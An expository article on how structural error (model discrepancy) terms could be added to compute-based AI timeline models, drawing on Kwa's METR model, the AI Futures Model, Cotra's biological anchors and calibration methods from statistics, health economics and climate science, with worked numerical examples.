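# Structural error terms in compute-based AI timeline models

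## How compute-based models turn computing power into dates

A compute-based timeline model uses growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone, such as automating software engineering. The modeller estimates how much computing the milestone requires, projects how fast the supply will grow, and finds the year when the supply reaches the required amount. A structural error term is an uncertain quantity that the modeller adds to allow for what the equations leave out, such as a shortage of training data or a slow research step that extra hardware does not speed up. Statisticians call it model discrepancy and use it in other fields. No published timeline model appears to contain a formal term of this kind. Forecasters instead adjust their models' dates by hand.

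### Effective compute, the requirement and the gap

AI researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Training, the stage at which an AI system learns from data, uses enormous numbers of them. Counting these operations captures only part of AI progress, because algorithms also improve. According to *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research institute Epoch AI, the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score has halved roughly every 9 to 16 months.

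Modellers therefore multiply training compute by the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of a reference year, and call the product effective compute. If a company trains a system with 10²⁶ FLOP, using algorithms 100 times as efficient as those of the reference year, the system's effective compute is 10²⁸ FLOP, the amount the older algorithms would have needed for equal performance.

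Defining the concept by "equal performance" requires some measure of capability, which modellers have to choose, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out in August 2026. The group also said that the idea that a single compute number determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Modellers keep the concept because it puts hardware and software on one scale.

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so it is convenient to measure it in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten; three OOM is a factor of a thousand. The requirement is a model's estimate of the effective compute needed to reach the milestone. The gap is the number of OOM by which the requirement exceeds today's effective compute.

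If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, it gains the same number of OOM every year. Call that number g and the gap G. After t years the gain is g × t, and the milestone arrives when the gain equals the gap, so that g × t = G. Dividing by g gives the simplest timeline model there is:

arrival time in years = gap in OOM ÷ growth in OOM per year

Effective compute for training has recently grown by about 1 OOM a year. Davidson and Houlden put the growth at about tenfold a year in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In a February 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa uses as inputs a fivefold yearly gain from software and a 2.6-fold yearly gain from compute (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*). These multiply to a factor of 13, or 1.1 OOM.

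The base case here, invented for illustration, has a gap of 3 OOM and growth of 1.1 OOM a year for three years, then 0.6 OOM a year. The slowdown reflects a common expectation that chip production, investment and energy supply cannot keep expanding at the present pace. The milestone arrives after 3 ÷ 1.1 = 2.7 years, just before growth slows. With a gap of 4 OOM, the first three years supply 3.3 OOM and the remaining 0.7 OOM takes another 1.2 years, for a total of 4.2 years. The extra factor of ten delays the milestone by about 17 months, compared with 11 months if growth had not slowed.

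### Where the requirement and the growth rate come from

Published models elaborate on this division and differ mostly in where they get its two inputs. The oldest models, by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, took the requirement from the human brain and compared computers with its operations per second, as the AI Futures Project recounts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

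Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked instead how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), one with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra weighed six hypotheses, or anchors. Three of them assume a neural network that runs on somewhat more computation than the brain, about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed, and they estimate its training cost as

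training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is the FLOP per second of thinking, P is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, and K and α are constants that convert P into a number of learning episodes. H is the length of an episode, meaning how long the system must act before feedback shows whether a change to it helped. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for H, and the median requirement accordingly ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. At 1 OOM a year, that spread alone is worth seven years. The other anchors drew on the computation in a human lifetime, the computation in evolution, and the size of the genome. Cotra also reserved 10% of the probability for the case in which all six fall well short. For growth, the report projected trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency.

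*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept this kind of requirement but replaced steady growth with a feedback loop. Research spending drives hardware and software progress, and AI that can already do part of the research speeds up the rest. The loop requires a second threshold, the effective compute at which AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks by economic value. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

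Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a compute requirement that is not based on biology. Their Direct Approach starts from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a network's prediction error, its size and its training data. It estimates how small the error must become before a trained judge needs a very long text to tell the system's writing from an expert's. Epoch AI built a forecast around this method, with a default text length based on the length of a scientific manuscript. The forecast models growth as the product of investment, hardware performance per dollar and algorithmic progress. It caps both investment and algorithmic progress. For example, spending on a single training run cannot exceed a set share of world output. The compute requirement is a soft upper bound, since someone may find a method that needs less compute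 than imitating human text.

*GATE* includes investment in the calculation. An idealised planner divides the economy's output between consumption, computing hardware, research and other capital, and this division determines how fast effective compute grows. The compute requirement becomes a range, over which the share of automated tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. *GATE*'s documentation lists data availability and limits on parallel work among the factors that effective compute leaves out.

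The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, uses benchmarks to set the requirement. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a set success rate. The modellers then guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would have. The model simulates growth from human labour, AI labour, computing for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

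*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It also gave a simplified uplift forecast, which is the arrival-time equation in different units. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the milestone. Under these estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

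### Kwa's model in full

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa's model for METR simplifies it to eight, few enough to take in at once, and forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development. It consists of an equation for software and an equation for automation:

S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f(t) = σ( v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac) )

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's value or range |
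|---|---|---|
| t | Time | From January 2026 |
| S | Software efficiency, the multiplier that better algorithms apply to compute | Initially growing fivefold a year |
| S′ | Rate at which S rises | Calculated |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; the yearly factor then declines from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058 |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
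| f | Share of research tasks that AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| α | Strength of the effect of labour on research output | α/(α + ζ) from 0.12 to 0.35 |
| ζ | Strength of the effect of compute on research output | α + ζ from 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How much harder software gains become as S rises | 0.3 to 1 |
| E_hac | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
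| v | Speed at which added effective compute turns into automation | 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 |
| σ | Logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a share between 0 and 1 | Fixed |

In the software equation, people work only on tasks that AI cannot yet do. When AI can do half the tasks, the same staff put twice as much labour into each remaining one, and when it can do 99%, a hundred times as much. Kwa assumes that no task can substitute for another, so the human tasks limit how fast research can go. The exponent α then reduces the benefit of the extra labour, because adding labour in parallel has diminishing returns. With α at 0.2, near the middle of the range, putting a hundred times as much labour into each remaining task multiplies research output by only 2.5.

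Research output is the labour factor times C^ζ. The software progress it produces depends on β. Dividing both sides of the equation by S shows that the percentage growth of software is research output times S^(−β). A tenfold gain in efficiency therefore cuts the growth from a given research output to a tenth if β is 1, and to a half if β is 0.3.

In the automation equation, C × S is effective compute, and AI can do half the tasks when it equals E_hac. Reaching 73% requires effective compute to rise by a further factor of e^(1/v), which is between 4.5 and 67 over Kwa's range for v. The two equations form a loop because better software raises the automated share, which raises research output, which improves the software.

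Simple division gives a date close to the median of Kwa's simulations, which is 2032. Using the midpoints of two ranges, 0.375 for the automated share in January 2026 and 2.85 for 1/v, the gap between that share and 99% is 6.3 OOM. At a constant 1.1 OOM a year, the gap closes in 5.7 years, in the second half of 2031. Automation makes the date earlier, while slower compute growth and harder software problems make it later, and on these numbers the effects roughly cancel.

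The equations have three inputs to research: labour, compute and existing software. They have no term for data or for the time a training run takes. C and L follow fixed schedules, so the wider economy doesn't affect them. Kwa treats early research taste as part of coding and ignores its later development. Some of the simplifications are deliberately cautious, such as an automated share that approaches but never reaches 100%. Kwa nonetheless expects any reasonable timelines model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. The wall would be a combination of slower growth in compute and labour around 2030, no breakthroughs in architecture, and nothing new for AI companies to spend resources on. The schedules for C and L already include part of that combination, but the model has no variable for the rest and so gives it no probability.

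### Simulating the uncertainty

Kwa gives ranges for β and v because nobody knows either precisely. A prior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible the modeller finds different values of an unknown quantity before seeing a given set of data. Modellers commonly express its width as a standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the average. In a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, about two thirds of the probability falls within one standard deviation of the average.

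The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be if the unknown quantity had a particular value. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every value, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, the distribution that takes the data into account. Epoch AI updated the prior for the Direct Approach in this way. That prior gave some probability to compute requirements that existing training runs had already met. But runs of up to about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI, which would be unlikely if the requirement were low, so the posterior gave more probability to higher requirements.

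These models usually use Monte Carlo simulation to turn distributions over inputs into a distribution over dates. A computer draws one value for each uncertain parameter, runs the model, records the arrival date, and repeats this many times. In the base case, one run might draw a gap of 2.2 OOM and early growth of 1.3 OOM a year, so the milestone arrives after 1.7 years. Another might draw a gap of 3.4 OOM and early growth of 0.9 OOM a year. That growth closes 2.7 OOM in the first three years, and the remaining 0.7 OOM takes 1.2 years at the slower later rate, so the milestone arrives after 4.2 years. The forecast probability of arrival by a certain year is the share of runs in which the milestone has arrived by then. In Epoch AI's version, the milestone arrives once algorithmic progress times investment times FLOP per dollar exceeds the requirement.

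The procedure measures parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the inputs, assuming the equations are right. More runs make the curve smoother, but every run uses the same equations. None of Kwa's simulated futures would include a data shortage that halved software progress in 2028, however many were run. A modeller could widen the range for β until some runs were as slow as a shortage would make them, but that range is a judgement about how quickly research gets harder, not about how likely a shortage is. The *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) accordingly classed the Direct Approach's output as a conditional forecast, which depends on scaling laws continuing and on the analytical assumptions.

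Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model's equations let software improvements take effect without a new training run. The AI Futures Project then added the training step, which lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder. No choice of parameter values in the earlier version could have represented the delay from training. Omissions can also make modeled progress too slow. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive set of simulations had given that pace a probability below 4%. They could not tell whether the parameter values or the equations were wrong.

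## What a structural error term represents

A model's forecast can be wrong because its inputs are wrong or because its equations are. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) proposed a formula that separates these two sources of error. Until then, modellers had typically adjusted a model's parameters until its output fitted the data, then used the fitted values to predict. Kennedy and O'Hagan also included the remaining uncertainty about the parameters in their predictions, and tried to correct for errors that persist even with the best-fitting parameters.

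### The equation and its parts

In words, the formula is:

observation = model output at the best parameter values + discrepancy + measurement noise

In symbols:

z(x) = m(x, θ*) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions under which z was observed, m for the model, θ* for the best values of its parameters, δ for the discrepancy and ε for the noise. Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration* says that the original formula also multiplied the model's output by an unknown constant, which most later papers leave out.

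The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* illustrates the formula with a wiffle ball, a light plastic ball with holes. Derek Bingham and Jason Loeppky timed 63 falls, three from each of 21 heights. The model calculates the fall time from height x using two parameters, the acceleration due to gravity and the strength of air drag. Such a model leaves out moving air and the ball's spin, so its times may be wrong even with the right parameters. The term δ(x) is this error at height x, and the noise ε is the error in timing a single drop.

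Repeated drops help separate noise from discrepancy. Timing errors vary from drop to drop, so averaging many drops from one height removes most of them. The discrepancy remains because every drop from that height shares it, and it is likely to be similar at neighbouring heights. Kennedy and O'Hagan therefore treated δ as an unknown curve and gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby conditions usually have similar errors. In a timeline model, x could be the calendar date, and if the forecast for 2027 is too optimistic, the forecast for 2028 probably is too.

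### The best parameter values of a wrong model

When a parameter is a property of the real world, its best value is the actual one. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation of a statistical software package, gives the example of the acceleration due to gravity, which is 9.81 metres per second squared. Other inputs are tuning parameters, which stand in for a process that is too complex or too poorly understood to model directly. No measurement could reveal their true values, so the best value is whichever makes the model perform best by some chosen standard, such as closeness to past data.

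A parameter's true value can differ from the value that best fits the data. Suppose a ball takes 1.0 second to fall 4 metres, and a model that ignores drag calculates the fall time as √(2 × height ÷ g). With g at its true value of 9.81, the model gives 0.90 seconds, a discrepancy of 0.10 seconds. With g at 8, the model gives 1.0 second and there is no discrepancy at this height, although gravity is not that weak anywhere on the Earth's surface. There is still a discrepancy at other heights, because drag has less effect on a short fall than on a long one. The size of the discrepancy therefore depends on whether the modeller uses the true value of g or the best-fitting one. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) offers the rule of thumb that a discrepancy term can correct a model's predictions, but that correcting its parameter estimates is much harder.

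Some parameters in timeline models are facts about the world, such as the factor by which training compute grew last year. Kwa's β, which sets how much harder software gains become as software improves, is closer to a tuning parameter, because one exponent may not describe research for decades. If scarce data slowed progress, the best-fitting β would overstate research difficulty because it would also reflect the shortage.

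Rougier (2009), in *Notes on statistical modelling for complex systems*, called it a subtle question whether an imperfect model has correct parameter values at all, but observed that almost all scientific practice proceeds as if it did. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, are more critical of this assumption. The formula implies that a single run at the best values contains all the information the model can provide about the world, which they consider unlikely in practice. They point out that an improved version of the same model would generally have different best values, and that the modeller cannot consistently make the same claim for both versions. A timeline modeller who expects to revise the equations within months, as the AI Futures Project did in 2026, should treat "best values" as a convenient simplification.

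### Parameters, noise and chance

Rougier defines structural uncertainty as the uncertainty about the real system that would remain even if we knew the correct parameter values. The range for β in Kwa's model expresses parameter uncertainty, while the simulations' inability to produce a data shortage is a structural error.

Measurement noise affects only what people observe. METR estimates an AI system's time horizon from a limited set of tasks, and a different set would have given a somewhat different figure for the same system. This noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

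Chance affects when discoveries happen. If history restarted from January 2026 with the same staff, computers and software, researchers would probably make their next large discovery in a different month. A modeller can represent this by simulating random events, so that the same inputs give different outputs. Kwa's equations contain no random events, so one set of parameter values always gives the same date. The error term in such a model has to cover chance along with everything else the equations omit.

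Extending a model can turn some of its structural error into parameter uncertainty. While the AI Futures Model left out the time needed to train a new system, the omission was a structural error. Once a model includes that step, uncertainty about how long training takes is parameter uncertainty. *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (Strong, Oakley and Chilcott, 2012) describes such changes as transferring uncertainty from structure to inputs. It says this can be worth doing even when total uncertainty does not shrink, because uncertainty about inputs is generally easier to manage.

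### Forecasting what nobody has observed

The ball's 63 fall times show directly how far off the model is. Timeline modellers have no such data, because nobody has observed the arrival of an Automated Coder, let alone several arrivals under different conditions. They therefore can't measure how far a model's date is from the real one.

Strong and colleagues faced the same difficulty in health economics, where models predict the costs and benefits of treatments over many years and hardly anyone measures the outcome under each alternative. Researchers may have partial evidence, such as a trial that shows how well a drug works after two years when the decision depends on its effects over ten. Such results can support one assumption over another, but they leave other parts of the model untested. Similarly, benchmark scores test the part of an AI forecasting model that predicts those scores, but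 provide little evidence about the part that uses them to predict the automation of research.

Modelers often handle structural uncertainty by building several models and averaging them, with more weight on those that fit the data better. Strong and colleagues saw two obstacles to this. Weighting whole models by fit requires observations of the final output, which are missing, and the standard weights are only certain to converge on the true model, as data accumulate, if that model is in the set. For timelines, averaging would also preserve any omission that the models share.

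A modeller could instead guess the total error directly. Strong and colleagues thought that a crude guess should always be possible, for example by asking whether the true benefit of a treatment could exceed the model's figure by a billion pounds, a million, or only a hundred. For a timeline, the modeller could ask whether the milestone could arrive fifty years after the model's date, or five years, or a few months. This is hard to answer well because it requires judging everything in the model at once.

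### Attaching errors inside the model

Strong and colleagues therefore attached errors to the parts of a model. Their example modeled whether doctors in the UK should prescribe exercise. It links the prescription to exercise habits, habits to the risks of heart disease, stroke and diabetes, and those diseases to costs and health. The output is the net benefit per person in pounds, with a year of life in full health valued at £20,000. When they varied only the parameters, the average net benefit was £247, with a 95% range from a loss of £315 to a gain of £1,002, and the probability that prescribing exercise was worthwhile was 77%.

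They then divided the model into sub-functions, small formulas that each calculate one quantity from a few others, and asked whether each would give the true output given the true inputs. Some formulas pass this test by definition. For example, the disease risk of people who exercise equals the risk of inactive people multiplied by the relative risk, because that is what "relative risk" means. Other formulas fail, such as the one that calculated the cost of treating someone with both stroke and diabetes by adding the costs of treating each disease alone. Real costs may not add up that way.

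In *When is a model good enough?*, Strong and Oakley (2014) attached an uncertain error, which they call an internal discrepancy term, wherever a formula could fail, 48 in all. They centred each error on zero and gave it a standard deviation of 5% of the quantity it corrected. Goldstein and colleagues use almost the same phrase for something narrower, the errors that a modeller can assess by experimenting on the model itself, for instance by letting a fixed parameter drift over time.

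| Version of the exercise model | Average net benefit | 95% range | Probability that prescribing is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty only | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| With 48 discrepancy terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| After revising the weakest formula | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

The terms widened the range considerably. Learning all the structural errors would have reduced the variance of the output about twice as much as learning all the parameters. The errors that mattered most were in the formula for the share of people in each state of health. This formula assumed that the share who keep exercising stays constant over the years. Assuming instead that people gradually stop exercising reduced the average benefit by more than two thirds.

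Errors centred on zero had left the average at £247, but the omission they represented turned out to shift the result in one direction. Strong and colleagues allow for errors centred elsewhere, but say that using one amounts to judging the original model wrong. For timelines, that judgement may often be justified. A forecaster who believes the missing steps mostly cause delay should centre the error on a delay.

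The authors chose the figure of 5% by informal judgement. They repeated the analysis with 81 combinations of halved, doubled and unchanged values, and the same formula stood out each time. The finding about where the model was weak is therefore fairly robust, but the width of the range depends on the unmeasured 5% figure. The authors thought the method was most useful for finding weak points, and said that a full account of the uncertainty would typically need more careful judgements.

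### Three links in a timeline model

The same question applies to a timeline model, illustrated here with Kwa's equations and the base case of a 3 OOM gap. Strong and colleagues advise choosing sub-functions whose inputs and outputs people can observe. Kwa's automation equation goes straight from effective compute to the share of research tasks that AI can do. Adding a measure of capability between them, such as the time horizon, splits the equation into two links, and people can observe both effective compute and the capability measure in the first link.

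**From research inputs to algorithmic progress.** Even with the true amounts of labour and compute, the true software efficiency and the true exponents, the software equation would give the same rate of progress whether good training data were plentiful or exhausted, and whether a typical experiment took a day or three months, so it needs an error term. In Kwa's inputs, software contributes a fivefold gain a year, or 0.7 OOM. A shortage that halved the 0.7 OOM for one year would reduce progress by 0.35 OOM and, in the base case, delay the milestone by about four months. Progress could also be faster than the equation predicts if researchers found an unusually productive new method.

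The next step, from software efficiency to effective compute, needs no structural error term because it is correct by definition, like the relative risk in the exercise model.

**From effective compute to capability.** Two AI systems with the same effective compute can differ in what they can do, because their developers used different data or let them compute for longer before answering. The AI Futures Project's doubts about summarising capability in a single compute number concern this link. Modellers can compare effective compute estimates with test results for existing systems to see how widely the systems scatter around the fitted relationship, but the forecast has to cover future ones. If future systems performed only as well as the model predicted for half an OOM less effective compute, the gap in the base case would in effect grow to 3.5 OOM, and the milestone would arrive about seven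 months later.

**From capability to automation.** In the original AI Futures Model, this link relied on a guess at the Automated Coder's time horizon. Whether the link contains a structural error depends on what the "true" horizon means. If it means whatever horizon the first Automated Coder turns out to have, the link is correct by definition and all the uncertainty is in the parameter. But nobody can estimate a number defined that way, so a modeller has to reason from something known, such as the length of engineers' projects. That reasoning leaves out vague instructions, work that no automatic test can check, and coordination with colleagues. The error term covers the difference between the horizon that project lengths suggest and the one needed to replace engineers. This term is the hardest of the three to judge because the link's output is the milestone itself.

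When a company is slow to hand work over to AI, the delay is an error in the link from research inputs to algorithmic progress, because the software equation treats every task that AI can do as already handed over. The delay does not make Kwa's f wrong, since f is the share of tasks that AI can do.

Strong and colleagues treated their errors as independent unless they had a good reason not to, and timeline modellers often have one. For example, scarce data could both slow algorithmic progress and reduce the capability that a given amount of effective compute yields. Independent errors would then understate the chance that both links fall short together. Small errors can also grow in timeline models, which contain a feedback loop that the exercise model lacks. If automation falls short, software improves more slowly, which holds back automation in later years.

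### Climate models

Climate scientists also project a complex system into conditions that nobody has observed. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of model discrepancy gives several reasons why a climate model will never match the climate exactly, including simplified physics, approximate solutions to the equations, and features that nobody knew to include. For forecasting in general, Goldstein and colleagues use one discrepancy for past observations and another for future outcomes, and the first is informative about the second only to the extent that they are related. Climate scientists can study the past discrepancy using long records of the quantities they forecast, such as temperature, whereas timeline modellers have records of compute and benchmark scores but none of the milestone.

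Goldstein and colleagues also describe an earlier study of whether part of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation might shut down. The model divided the ocean into compartments with water flowing between them. To represent circulation that it did not capture, the researchers added a notional extra compartment and assessed how the changed flow would affect each component of the model. This gave the omission a physical form, unlike a plain margin of error. A timeline modeller could similarly add a notional stock of training data to Kwa's software equation to learn roughly how large an error its absence might cause. The modeller would not treat the stock as a forecast of data supply.

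### The fudge-factor objection

A sceptic may object that a structural error term is only a fudge factor, because it describes no mechanism, its size comes from the modeller's judgement, and the modeller can make it wide enough to reconcile the model with any evidence.

The usual answer is that leaving the term out is also a judgement about its size, because it sets δ to exactly zero with complete certainty. Rougier calls this "a gross mistake for complex systems" and argues that even a crude assessment of the error is better than assuming it is zero. According to mogp-emulator's documentation, every conclusion drawn without the term depends on the model representing reality perfectly. Predictions become overconfident, and modellers may discard a useful model because it doesn't match the data exactly.

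This answer gives a reason not to set the error term to zero, but it does not support any other value. A crude estimate that is far too wide can be worse than none. If the model were roughly right, for example, a term that spread the base case's arrival date evenly over a century would make the forecast less useful. The complaint about evidence is also fair unless the modeller fixes the size of the term before seeing the data that will test the forecast. Strong and colleagues partly agree with the sceptic about the missing mechanism. Where suitable data exist and the error matters, they would rather build the omitted process into the model, because decision-makers will prefer distributions based on data to a modeller's opinion.

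The method is not settled practice in health economics either. *Exploring structural uncertainty in model-based economic evaluations* (2015) reported that the guidelines of national funding bodies did not define structural uncertainty well, and called for research into which analyses would best inform decisions. AI forecasters already apply a fudge factor whenever they move a model's date by hand. A formal error term would not make that judgement more accurate, but it would record the size and location of the adjustment so that other people could dispute them.

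## Where the term can enter the model

A modeller can add a structural error term to the date a timeline model predicts or to a quantity inside the model. Adding it to the date is easier because the equations stay the same. *Learning About Structural Errors in Models of Complex Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches for systems such as the atmosphere and lists three drawbacks of correcting only the output. The correction is hard to keep consistent with what scientists know about the process. It improves predictions only of the quantity it was fitted to. It is also hard to interpret because it combines errors from unrelated parts of the model.

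All three drawbacks apply to timelines. Suppose a forecaster adds two years to a model's date for the Automated Coder. This adjustment gives no information about when AI will replace a company's researchers, and a critic can't tell whether it represents scarce data or slow chip deliveries. If the forecaster instead lowers the growth rate by a quarter, every later milestone moves too, and anyone can compare the lower rate with next year's figures. The disadvantage, as Wu and colleagues point out, is that a mismatch between forecast and data is then only indirect evidence about an error inside the model.

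The base case, with its gap of 3 OOM and growth that slows from 1.1 to 0.6 OOM a year after three years, is simple enough to show what each placement does. With that growth, the arrival time T, in years, for a gap of G is:

T(G) = G ÷ 1.1, if G is 3.3 or less

T(G) = 3 + (G − 3.3) ÷ 0.6, if G is more than 3.3

With G = 3, the milestone arrives after 2.73 years. The base-case calculations that follow are illustrations, not forecasts.

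### An error in the requirement

The milestone may need more or less effective compute than the model estimates. If δ is the error in OOM, the gap becomes 3 + δ and

arrival time = T(3 + δ)

One extra OOM delays the arrival by 1.44 years, to 4.17 years, because most of that OOM has to come after growth slows. One OOM fewer advances the arrival by 0.91 years, to 1.82 years. An error that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 OOM therefore delays the average arrival by about three months, even though the error averages zero.

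This placement suits omissions that change how hard the milestone is but not the rate of yearly progress. For example, if a benchmark omits part of an engineer's job, the modeller will underestimate what replacing engineers requires.

### An error in the growth rate

A bottleneck may instead slow progress in every year. If m multiplies the growth rate throughout, the milestone arrives when m times the original growth adds up to 3 OOM, which happens when the original growth would have added up to 3 ÷ m. Multiplying growth by m is therefore the same as dividing the gap by m:

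arrival time = T(3 ÷ m)

| Growth multiplier m | Equivalent gap (OOM) | Equivalent δ (OOM) | Arrival (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.73 |
| 0.75 | 4 | +1 | 4.17 |
| 0.6 | 5 | +2 | 5.83 |
| 0.5 | 6 | +3 | 7.50 |

A 25% slowdown has the same effect as one extra OOM. Halving growth costs 4.8 years, while doubling it saves only 1.4.

These equivalences hold only for a gap of 3 OOM. Without either error, a harder milestone with a gap of 6 OOM would arrive after 7.5 years. One extra OOM delays it to 9.2 years, and a 25% slowdown delays it to 10.8. A modeller who forecasts a series of milestones therefore has to choose which error to model. An error in one milestone's requirement need not affect the others, but slower growth delays them all, and the distant ones most.

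The arrival date also depends on when the slowdown starts. If growth halves only after two years, the base case has gained 2.2 OOM by then. It gains another 0.55 OOM in the third year and the remaining 0.25 OOM at 0.3 OOM a year, so the milestone arrives after 3.8 years instead of 7.5.

### An error that accumulates

Progress can also drift away from the model through many small surprises, such as a late discovery, an early shipment of chips, or a research team changing employer. A random walk represents this by adding a random shock to the model's growth in each period and keeping every shock in the running total. The volatility s is the standard deviation of one year's combined shocks, in OOM. Independent shocks partly cancel, so after t years their total has a standard deviation of s × √t. If s is 0.3, that is 0.3 OOM after one year and 0.6 after four. By contrast, a growth rate that is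 wrong by 0.3 OOM a year would produce an error of 1.2 OOM after four years.

Forecasters of other technologies have used this approach. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled falling costs as a random walk around a steady exponential trend and applied the model to 53 technologies. They derived a formula for how forecast errors grow with time, then tested it by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with actual costs. The formula worked well enough that the errors of many technologies, over different periods, fit a single distribution.

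A timeline model needs the spread of arrival times rather than the spread of progress. If growth is constant at g, the time when the walk first closes a gap of G has

average = G ÷ g

variance = G × s² ÷ g³

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Physicists use the same result for a particle that moves at a steady average speed while random jolts push it about, and *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017) gives it in that form. *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) gives the case where s is 1. The formula is easy to reconstruct. At the expected arrival time, G ÷ g, the shocks have a standard deviation of s × √(G ÷ g) OOM. Dividing by g turns OOM into years, and squaring gives the variance.

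With a gap of 3 OOMs, constant growth of 1.1 OOMs per year and s at 0.3, the average arrival time is 2.73 years and the standard deviation is 0.45 years. With growth of 0.6 OOMs per year, the average is 5 years and the standard deviation is 1.1 years. Slower growth widens the spread because the shocks have longer to build up and each OOM of error takes more time to offset.

Growth is not constant in the base case, so its modeller would have to simulate the walk. The average arrival would be later than 2.73 years, because runs that fall behind finish at the slow rate. The formula also assumes independent shocks, whereas Farmer and Lafond allowed for correlation between them. If bad years tend to follow bad years, the total spreads faster than s × √t. In the extreme case of a lasting shortage, all the shocks have the same sign, and an error in the growth rate describes the shortage better than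 a walk does.

### A delay or a block

Some omissions are events that either happen or don't. A company may turn out to need a breakthrough that nobody has made, or a war may interrupt the supply of chips. The modeller can give such an event a probability p and a length D:

arrival time = T(3) + D with probability p, and T(3) otherwise

If each simulated run has a 30% chance of a two-year delay, the milestone arrives after 2.73 years in 70% of runs and after 4.73 years in the rest. The average is 3.33 years, which matches none of the runs. Some AI Futures Project forecasters already adjust simulated dates by hand with delays and caps.

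A block is a delay that does not end within the forecast's horizon. If a block has a 20% probability, the forecast probability of arrival cannot exceed 80%, and the average arrival time is undefined. The median still exists, but it moves to the date by which 62.5% of the unblocked runs have arrived, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Cotra reserved 10% for the case in which every anchor is too low, which had a similar effect.

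The modeller also has to specify whether effective compute keeps growing during a delay. Suppose a second milestone needs one OOM more than the first, so that the base case reaches it after 4.17 years. If a two-year delay holds up only the first milestone while effective compute keeps growing, the second milestone's requirement is still met at 4.17 years, before the first milestone arrives at 4.73 years. If the event stops growth for two years, the second milestone slips to 6.17 years.

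### Which omissions belong where

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) names five inputs that could hold back AI's self-improvement: human labour, compute for experiments, compute to run AI researchers, data, and compute for training. Whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how well the others can replace it. Published models differ in which of these inputs they omit, and they also omit some factors that are not on the list.

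A long tail of research tasks that AI cannot do could keep human labour necessary. In Kwa's model for METR, AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI passes full automation at a finite capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the human-only share of tasks shrinks by a fixed percentage with each 1% rise in technology. This uncertainty belongs in the requirement, and Kwa's equation shows how large it could be. Cutting the human share of tasks from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1/v OOM, or between 1.5 and 4.2 OOM over Kwa's range. If the modeller assumed that replacing a research staff needs 99% automation and it actually needs 99.9%, the base case's arrival would move to between 5 and 9.5 years. These figures are probably too high, because the base case ignores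 the faster growth that would come from AI doing 99% of research.

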